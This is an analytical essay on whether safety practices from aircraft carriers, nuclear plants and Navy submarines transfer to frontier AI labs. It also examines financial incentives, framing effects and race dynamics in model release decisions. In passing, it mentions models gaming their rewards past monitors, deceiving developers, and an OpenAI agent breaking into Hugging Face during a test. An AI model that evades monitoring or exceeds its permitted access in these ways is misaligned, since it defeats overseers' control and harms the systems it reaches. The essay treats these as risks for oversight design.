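Anyone on an aircraft carrier's deck, however junior, must stop flight operations if they see a serious danger, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticise a false alarm but don't punish it, and they often praise a correct one in public. By contrast, Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, could advise against it but had no authority to stop it.

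An aircraft carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues expected this to be a weakness but concluded that it helped, because people who are always teaching or learning a job are slower to become complacent. This training takes time at sea, and when the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

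Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, tried to explain what people in such organisations do from moment to moment, and identified five habits. The practices in the table come from Dietterich's (2018) summary for AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

| Habit | Example of a practice |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff study every near miss, and treat a long spell without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough |
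| Reluctance to simplify | People with different training review the same event and argue for different explanations |
| Sensitivity to operations | A small group watches the system at all times and checks whether known inputs explain its behaviour |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams rehearse surprises, including how to form a new team quickly around a new problem |
| Under-specification of structures, which later writers call deference to expertise | Anyone can halt operations, and reports of an anomaly go to everyone, in case the person who understands it sits far from the usual reporting line |

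NASA lacked the last of these habits, since Thiokol's objection never reached the top officials who approved the Challenger launch. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, says that people in reliable organisations assume each day will be a bad one, and that this state of mind is hard to sustain.

### Whether the habits caused the record

Roberts concedes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that most of this research still begins by choosing organisations that look reliable. Researchers who study only successful organisations can list their shared habits, but can't tell how many other organisations had the same habits and failed. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) adds that the research has simplified the processes that stop its recommendations from working.

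The Berkeley team also studied parts of organisations, such as a flight deck, rather than whole organisations, and reliability in one part need not spread to the others. PG&E, the utility that runs Diablo Canyon, also owned a gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. Roberts herself cites the explosion as a failure to operate reliably. An AI lab could likewise have an excellent team for biological risks and still be careless with its coding agents.

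Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, doubted that any habits would be enough to prevent accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed, because a light in the control room showed that it had been sent the signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. The combination of these minor faults destroyed the reactor.

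Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He thought these properties also called for incompatible kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. The carriers are a partial answer to this, because their crews follow rank in routine work and defer to whoever knows most when the pace increases.

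The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The overall record favoured the high-reliability view, since no weapon had ever exploded by accident, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

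Sagan was especially doubtful about backups. Extra safeguards add complexity, lead each checker to rely on the others, and encourage managers to push the system harder. In the 1960s, for example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling over Thule in Greenland so its crew could report whether the early-warning radar there was still standing. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the silence for a Soviet attack.

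The near misses fit Perrow's theory better than the high-reliability view, but they don't settle the argument. Somebody or something kept each one from becoming an accident, as defenders of high reliability would expect. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually but not when. High-reliability theory is hard to refute too if an organisation stops counting as highly reliable after its first disaster. Neither theory estimates how much good habits lower the rate of accidents, which someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know.

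### The Navy's submarines before and after SUBSAFE

The best before-and-after record comes from American submarines. USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The Navy believes ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

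The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% below standard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in all, but the submarine still went to sea.

Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme that aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface. Shipyards must keep signed records of the material, work and tests for every part that matters to those aims, for as long as the submarine exists. Some records go back to the quarry the metal came from, according to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023). Sullivan said that without the records there is no certificate, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

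SUBSAFE also keeps programme managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule, from approving exceptions to its standards. A separate technical authority sets those standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. At NASA, by contrast, the same manager, Mulloy, both imposed the hold on shuttle flights and waived it. SUBSAFE staff take a yearly course in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

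Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men. Sullivan said that Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified and that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. NAVSEA reported the same record in 2023.

This is very encouraging, but comparing 16 losses with one exaggerates the improvement. Several of the 16 date from the Second World War, and only three came after it: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. Thresher arguably should not count either, because a programme that begins after a disaster will usually look good compared with the years before it. This leaves two losses in about 17 years before SUBSAFE and one in the 60 years after. If the risk and the number of submarines at sea had never changed, a split at least this uneven would still have occurred about one time in eight.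 The Navy also switched to nuclear submarines over the same period, so SUBSAFE may not explain all of the improvement.

People also disagree about Scorpion. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, count it as a SUBSAFE ship, lost after the Navy had cut safety work from an overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. The Navy denies that SUBSAFE had failed, but its accounts of the sinking differ. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, whereas NAVSEA says the cause is unknown. If the Navy did cut the overhaul, Scorpion is a warning against exempting ships from certification.

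SUBSAFE began to weaken after twenty years. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff were starting to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy had ordered an evaluation in 1984 and created an independent safety office the following year, so it noticed the problem before another submarine sank. I give this early detection more weight than the count of losses, since NASA saw a similar drift in its reviews and approved it.

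SUBSAFE's narrow scope leaves some risks uncovered, because the programme can certify the hull and ballast tanks but not whether a sonar operator will speak up. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions did not do so. The author thought the culture on board had gone from high to low reliability within hours.

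### Surveys of climate and injury

Surveys of safety climate cover many more organisations than case studies do, and researchers can compare employees' answers with injury records. But Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show a link between safety climate and safety performance.

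Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, later found a link between safety climate and accidents. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) looked separately at individual workers' views of the climate and the view a group shared. Safe behaviour was most strongly linked to workers' knowledge and motivation, followed closely by both kinds of climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the group's shared view. *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cited this and two other meta-analyses in calling climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes, but said that researchers knew much less about what creates a good climate. A lab would therefore have less evidence on how to improve its climate than on how to measure it.

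Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted injuries. This is probably because employees rate their employer's safety lower after seeing a colleague hurt and higher after an uneventful year. A good score can therefore reflect past luck. This is a serious problem for AI labs, which have never had a catastrophe to lower their scores.

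Safety climate probably still affects injuries to some degree, and injuries affect it in return. But a correlation of −0.3, for example, would account for only 9% of the variation in injuries between workplaces.

Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Most injuries come from falls, cuts and strains, and a company can reduce them with handrails and gloves without making an explosion any less likely. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Injury records also depend on people reporting injuries, so a workplace that punishes people for bad news may look safer than one where they report honestly.

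Catastrophes are too rare for the same statistical test. Suppose, using invented figures, that plants with a poor safety climate have a major accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and plants with a good one once in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need records of about 70 major accidents, which would take roughly 90,000 years of plant operation, or about 180 years with 500 plants to study.

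### Why AI labs might copy these practices

Dietterich, a computer scientist, argues that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes, so the people and the AI system together have to work as a high-reliability organisation. He is mainly concerned with the users of AI. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but 91% of the system's alerts were false alarms. Staff with time to check each alert could cope with that error rate, but an officer alerted by a body camera during an armed confrontation could not. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. This rule would be hard for a frontier lab to follow, because the lab may sell the same model to a careful hospital and a careless start-up.

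Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside apply the idea of safety culture to AI labs in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They recommend a chief risk officer, internal auditors, several independent layers of defence, and proof of safety before a project goes ahead. In one of their examples, a researcher at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model, and overnight the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could. The error did no harm, but review by a second person is meant to catch such mistakes.

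Kroll and colleagues think AI is less special than its developers believe. They list six failings that recur in disasters: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and blaming operators. In their example of suppressed bad news, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI lab could do the same with a worrying test result, and nothing about neural networks would make that harder.

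Kroll and colleagues also offer a precedent from the software industry. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, whose job is to keep services running. Their main tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that allowance, the company holds back new features until the service is stable again. Executives can often overrule this, but they have to explain the decision afterwards in a written review. Kroll and colleagues think the method works because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

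Error budgets show that software companies can accept a rule that stops a launch. But the method depends on failures that are common, minor and easy to count, so a lab could not set a monthly allowance for catastrophes. It could instead budget for lesser events, such as the number of times its agents do something they had no permission to do, and pause when the count goes over a limit. The lab would still have to assume that the lesser events have the same causes as catastrophes, an assumption that failed with injuries. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in its own right, so their argument for transfer is mainly about harm from AI systems already in use, and only partly about the extreme risks in the labs' safety frameworks.

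### Where AI differs

Aircraft carriers use old, proven equipment where they can. In the 1980s their radar operators still logged data with grease pencils, and crews adopted a change only after some unit had shown in the field that it worked better. A frontier lab replaces its central technology several times a year. The Navy has faced rapid change too, since within a few years of the Second World War it had to learn to handle jets and a redesigned flight deck, mostly by practice at sea. But people died while navies learned, and high-reliability organisations became reliable through years of accidents small enough for them to survive. When the Soviet Union was fitting out its own large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its crews would lose lives while learning to operate it unless they were remarkably lucky.

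Carriers also get far more repetitions than AI labs. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% per trial takes roughly 3,000 accident-free trials. A carrier makes that many cable settings in three to five days of heavy flying, while a lab with five major releases a year would need 600 years to reach the same number.

The science behind AI is immature as well. SUBSAFE inspectors know how much pressure a pipe must withstand and can test whether it does. No such test exists for the most important questions about a model, such as whether it would deceive its developers. A SUBSAFE official could not issue a certificate based on a judgement as subjective as Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4.6. Kroll and colleagues reply that surprising behaviour has always been common in complicated software and does not prove that AI is a new kind of thing. They are right, but engineers can usually find the cause of a fault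 in ordinary software by reading the code.

AI has no agreed safe operating range. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft five miles apart, which is far more than they need on most days, and everyone can see when two aircraft are too close. Nobody knows what the equivalent limit would be for a language model. The labs' capability thresholds are an attempt at such a limit, but each lab sets its own and judges whether its models have crossed it. This is an early problem for proposals to run labs like nuclear plants, such as David Robinson's, because reactor operators work within temperature and pressure limits that they did not invent.

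High staff turnover is less of an obstacle than it looks. Aircraft carriers replace nearly their whole crew in just over three years and still work well, because long-serving petty officers move between similar ships and teach the same jobs. A lab could try to do something similar by keeping some experienced safety staff out of the rush to release products, but their knowledge would go out of date much faster than a petty officer's.

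The hardest difference to manage is that AI systems increasingly act on their own. Unlike an aircraft carrier's landing cables, a model trained by reward can learn to do whatever scores well, including things its monitors miss. It can also act faster than people can follow and where they aren't looking, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Dietterich suggested that AI systems should watch the human organisation for overconfidence and have the power to halt its work. Labs may well need AI monitors, since no human team can review everything that thousands of agents do. But those monitors may share the faults of the models they watch. Combining different kinds of model, as Dietterich also suggested, would reduce that risk without removing it.

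Labs have some control over Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A model that runs only on the lab's own computers is more loosely coupled than one whose weights anyone can download, because the lab can switch it off. An agent that must wait for approval before each important step is more loosely coupled than one that works overnight without approval. Both restrictions cost money, but the lab can impose them without understanding the model any better.

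### Practice or ritual

A more basic objection, from a commenter on an AI safety forum, is that checklists work in aviation because people understand aircraft well, but most AI research is not so well understood. The commenter argued that if a lab imports expensive practices that don't fit its work, or can't simulate the failures those practices are meant to prevent, staff will follow them only as a formality. They will then get used to breaking the rules, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins. On this view, a badly chosen safety practice can be worse than none.

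Safety practices may become formalities that do little to prevent accidents. Roberts retells an old army story, probably untrue, about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist closed. A veteran finally explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a group's plan, had little effect when the others knew that the dissent was only a role. A lab that appoints an official critic may get the same result, especially if the critic can't see the data or delay a launch.

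Kroll and colleagues share the commenter's worry but draw a different conclusion. They warn against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system. They say a practice becomes a ritual when it has no power over decisions, whether or not it came from another industry. A practice has that power when the organisation has agreed in advance to act on a warning, so that staff don't have to win the same argument every time. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier can stop the landings with a signal, whereas the Thiokol engineers' warning only started a discussion.

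Evidence from organisations that have deliberately copied high-reliability methods would help settle whether a strong safety culture prevents accidents, but there is little of it. Hospitals have tried hardest to copy these methods, and one group in Iowa reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. However, it defined these events as departures from the standard of care that caused more than minor harm, and deciding which events qualify takes judgement. Nine years is also longer than most frontier labs have existed. A culture audit could show whether a lab's practices ever change a decision, but not whether they prevent disasters.

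I think the commenter is right about one half of a lab's work and wrong about the other. Protecting model weights, isolating agents during tests and responding to a breach are mature engineering problems. People know what failure looks like and can rehearse it, so SUBSAFE's methods should transfer well. For example, a lab could refuse to start a risky test until somebody outside the team had checked signed evidence that the isolation worked. But nobody yet knows what evidence would show whether a new model is dangerous, so a signature on that judgement would certify only an opinion.

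For that half, Dietterich and Perrow both support limiting or forgoing uses that no organisation could make reliable. As soon as Thresher sank in 1963, before SUBSAFE existed, the Navy similarly restricted how deep every submarine could dive until it understood the loss. A lab could limit who uses a new model and what the model can access, and relax those limits only as it learns how the model behaves.

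## How do incentives and framing change a release decision?

A lab that restricts a new model gives up sales, but most of the people it protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The rule for when to delay didn't account for this, because it added up losses without regard to who bears them. Executives who count only their own company's losses will release some models they would hold back if the company had to pay for all the harm. Their choice also depends on how the decision is described to them and what they expect rivals to do.

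### When the company pays for only part of the harm

Let f be the fraction of the loss that falls on the company. Delay then pays for the company when

(p₀ − p₁) × f × L > C

In the same invented example as before, an accident costs $100 billion and a delay costs $100 million. A company that bears 2% of the accident's cost would lose $2 billion. The delay costs 5% of that, so it is worthwhile for the company only if it cuts the probability of an accident by more than 5 percentage points. If the company counted everyone's losses, the threshold would be 0.1 percentage points.

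If extra months of testing cut the probability from 0.5% to 0.3%, they save the world an expected $200 million but save the company only $4 million, so the company releases. On these figures, it would never delay a model whose risk was below 5%, because testing could not reduce the risk by the five percentage points needed to justify the delay.

A real delay could cost far more than $100 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. If holding back a model for three months cost a twentieth of that, or about $850 million, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 42 percentage points to be worthwhile for the company. If the company counted everyone's losses, the threshold would be 0.85 points.

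A company also captures only part of the benefit of a good model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients who would have lived with an earlier release don't appear in a lab's accounts. But some of what a company loses by waiting is no loss to society, since customers who switch to a rival still get a model. A decision rule that counts only the company's own gains and losses can therefore err in either direction, though for extreme risks the harm it leaves out is probably much larger than the benefit.

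### Pay, investors and share offerings

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised about $81 billion, the largest offering on record, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that around 2,800 employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested shares.

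Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does. Suppose an immediate launch would raise the share price by 4% and an accident would make the shares worthless. An employee who owns shares can expect to make money from launching as long as it adds less than about 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident, no matter how many people the accident would harm.

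People have motives besides money. In September 2026, AI workers at several labs urged their executives to pause development, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times, though many of them presumably stood to gain from a stock market listing. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* in the Hindustan Times. The pledge weakens personal wealth as a motive, but a founder who expects the donations to do great good still has a reason to want a high share price.

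Computing contracts may push harder towards release than pay does. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres, roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it warned investors that slow growth could lead to default, because its income depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed. Still, the company could afford to delay a release by a few months. By thezvi's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, and it expected another $105 billion from the offering and a private share sale.

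Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in that private sale, including $10 billion each by Google and Nvidia. The shares generally carry no votes, so the buyers can't order a launch. But several sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, so they gain as both shareholders and suppliers when it grows.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection from shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders also keep control through a special class of share. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to provide an outside check. These arrangements will make it hard for new investors to force a release and may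 make it equally hard for the Trust to stop one.

A listing can also affect companies that have not yet listed. According to the Hindustan Times article, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, Anthropic's success adds to the pressure on OpenAI to list quickly. A lab courting investors has an obvious reason to launch something impressive before it lists. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether this has changed the date of any release, because a lab can nearly always give a technical reason for its timing.

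### Liability and reputation

Lawsuits and reputational damage both raise f, the fraction of the harm that the company bears. If either raised f from 2% to 50%, the required reduction in risk would shrink from 5 percentage points to 0.2.

Liability works best for harms of moderate size that a court can trace to one model, and the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Victims of a cyberattack might struggle to prove which model the attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. Anthropic concedes that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. At its closing value on the first day of trading, about $1.75 trillion, Anthropic could in theory cover a $100 billion loss, but at most 17.5% of a $10 trillion one. Its shares would be worth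 much less after a catastrophe, and no one could sue if the catastrophe killed everyone.

Reputation might matter more than liability to a company with a very high share price. If an accident cut Anthropic's value by 10%, its shareholders would lose $175 billion, which is more than the $100 billion of harm in the example. A delay would then be profitable even if it cut the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. So the 2% in the example could be far too low for an accident that the public blamed on one company.

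Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, a careless lab would also harm the reputations of careful ones, which would give the careful labs a selfish reason to want common rules.

Investors have so far shown little sign of punishing a lab for the possibility of disaster. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) picks out the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the usual legal warnings in the company's prospectus. The shares still sold for $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed. The price might have been higher without the risk, or investors may ignore extinction because no portfolio could protect them from it.

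### One choice in two frames

Now suppose that a delay means a certain loss of 50, in any unit, and a release carries a 50% chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 50 either way, so the decision rule ranks the two options equally. Most people still prefer one, and which one they prefer depends on how they see the choice.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people make such choices. It doesn't recommend that they choose this way. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually whatever they have or expect to have. In Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, a revised version comes with numbers estimated from experiments. A value function v gives the felt value of an outcome x:

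- For gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- For losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The exponent 0.88 means that each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

A weighting function w replaces the probability p with the weight that people act as if they gave it:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The function inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. For instance, a 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.170, and a 50% chance gets 0.454.

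Suppose a team treats a successful launch as its reference point because it has already promised one. Delay then feels like a certain loss of 50, with a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or −70.4. Release risks a loss of 100 and has a value of 0.454 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88), or −58.8. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the team will prefer release, because it feels less bad than delay.

A reviewer could describe the same choice using the disaster, a loss of 100, as the reference point. Delay is then a certain gain of 50, worth 31.3, and release is a 50% chance of gaining 100. That chance has a weight of 0.421, so release is worth 24.2. The theory now favours delay, although only the reference point has changed.

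The result is different if release carries a 10% chance of losing 100 and delay means a certain loss of 10. In the loss frame, delay then has a value of −17.1 and release −22.0. The team treats a 10% chance as if it were 17%, which outweighs its dislike of the certain loss. Under the theory, delay therefore has the higher value in both frames.

| Chance of losing 100 | Cost of delay | Frame | Value of delay | Value of release | Theory favours |
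|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Losses | −70.4 | −58.8 | Release |
| 50% | 50 | Gains from the worst case | 31.3 | 24.2 | Delay |
| 10% | 10 | Losses | −17.1 | −22.0 | Delay |
| 10% | 10 | Gains from the worst case | 52.4 | 41.0 | Delay |

With these numbers, preferences in the loss frame switch at a probability of about 25%. People who see delay as a loss will risk a likely disaster rather than delay, but will accept delay to avoid an unlikely one. A loss frame therefore doesn't necessarily make a lab reckless about rare catastrophes, although popular accounts of prospect theory often suggest that people facing losses always gamble.

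Tversky and Kahneman's raw data show the same switch. They asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and certain amounts. The median student treated a 50% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $42, which is less than the gamble's average loss of $50. The median student treated a 10% chance of losing $200 as equal to a certain loss of $23, which is more than the average loss of $20. A 25% chance of losing $100 was treated as equal to a certain loss of $23.50, close to the average of $25. The whole pattern, which also includes avoiding risk when gains are likely and seeking it when they are unlikely, appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

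A team that has promised nothing and treats the old model as its reference point would see a release as a gamble with a possible gain and a possible loss. Losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains, so this framing favours caution. Students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could win about $202. A lab can therefore make a release look less attractive by not announcing a date until the tests are finished.

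### Managers and very rare disasters

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choices from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items, though the effects were often somewhat weaker. Framing effects also appear when lives are at stake. In a 1981 experiment, most people preferred to save 200 of 600 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving them all. When another group read the same options in terms of deaths, most chose the gamble. Kühberger (1998) pooled 136 papers on framing and found a small to moderate effect, so framing might change a close decision but would seldom change a clear one.

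Professionals also make inconsistent choices about risk. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two pairs of bets on the Dow Jones index. In the first pair, 68% chose a certain $25,000 over a bet that might pay $75,000 or nothing. The second pair differed only in removing a $25,000 payment that both options had shared, and 77% then chose the riskier one. Removing a shared payment should not change a consistent person's preference. Tversky and Kahneman also cite a study in which oil executives showed the usual pattern over large but hypothetical sums.

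In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) used interviews and surveys of executives and found that managers thought of risk mainly as the size of a possible loss and paid little attention to its probability. They tended to disregard outcomes that seemed very unlikely, however serious, which gives more reason to worry about rare disasters. Many believed that skill and further work could bring a risk under control, and managers who were behind a target took more risks than those comfortably ahead.

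Tversky and Kahneman's formula doesn't help predict how people weigh very unlikely outcomes, because it fits probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. If a lab's executives overweight a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, they will delay a release too readily, and if they treat it as zero, they will go ahead. March and Shapira's study of managers suggests that executives would ignore the risk, but those managers ran ordinary businesses and had not been warned that their products might cause mass death.

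Lab executives also have no reliable probability to overweight. Tversky and Kahneman report that people often prefer betting on events in their own field to betting on a game of chance with matching odds, even when the odds in their field are vague. Engineers who know their model well may likewise be more willing to bet on it than the evidence justifies.

If managers take more risks when they are behind, release decisions may be most dangerous just after a rival pulls ahead.

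### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

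A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it on average, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

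s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise they skip some precautions, and they skip more when there are more teams, when enmity is higher, and when skill matters less relative to risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own skill and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, meaning that the range of possible skill is twice what a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions.

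| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The rise from left to right is surprising because openness usually seems safer. When teams know everyone's skill, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so the closer the race, the less careful it can be. AI labs are nearest to the right-hand column because they constantly publish test scores, which reveal skill. But the model doesn't cover information about other teams' precautions, which labs would need in order to trust one another.

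Enmity partly depends on a lab's culture. Amodei writes that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. Staff who think this way about a foreign rival have high enmity towards it, whatever their commercial interests, and will accept more risk to stay ahead.

The model has one race with one winner, while real labs release several AI models a year and learn from each. Its teams can't stop halfway, merge or answer to a government, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers and agreements as remedies. Its percentages are not forecasts, but the model shows how careful teams could end up taking great risks without anyone wanting to.

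### "A rival would release it anyway"

Labs often argue that delay achieves little because somebody else will soon release a similar model. If a rival would do so with probability q, and its model would cause the same harm, delay reduces the world's risk by (1 − q) times as much as it would without the rival. At q = 90%, delay has to be ten times as effective at reducing the risk from the lab's own model to be worthwhile.

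The claim is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model, so a second may add little danger. It is much weaker for accidents. Suppose two labs each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster with their own agents. If one lab holds back, the total risk is 1%, and if both go ahead it is 1.99%. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and caution at OpenAI could have prevented this whatever Anthropic or Google was doing.

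The claim also assumes that a rival's plans are fixed, although the rival is probably watching its competitors too. If five labs each release a model because they expect the other four to, all their predictions come true, and their executives may still believe they had no choice.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none raced. Promises to slow down are then useless without someone to enforce them. But if each lab would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, the problem is easier, and the labs mainly need proof that everyone is keeping to the deal.

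Executives' public statements fit the easier problem better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside rivals, according to two people at the meeting whom The Irish Times cites. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI expected research to continue but said that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Such statements are easy to make, and a lab might agree to slow down while hoping that only the others would. Still, they make it harder for any of these labs to claim that its rivals are certain to keep going.

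### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a joint slowdown, which employees at several labs had already called for in an open letter. He argued that labs had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities because AI was now speeding up the development of its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

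His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

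Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it studying the models they have. This is a claim about p₀ − p₁, the amount by which delay lowers the risk, but he gave no number for it.

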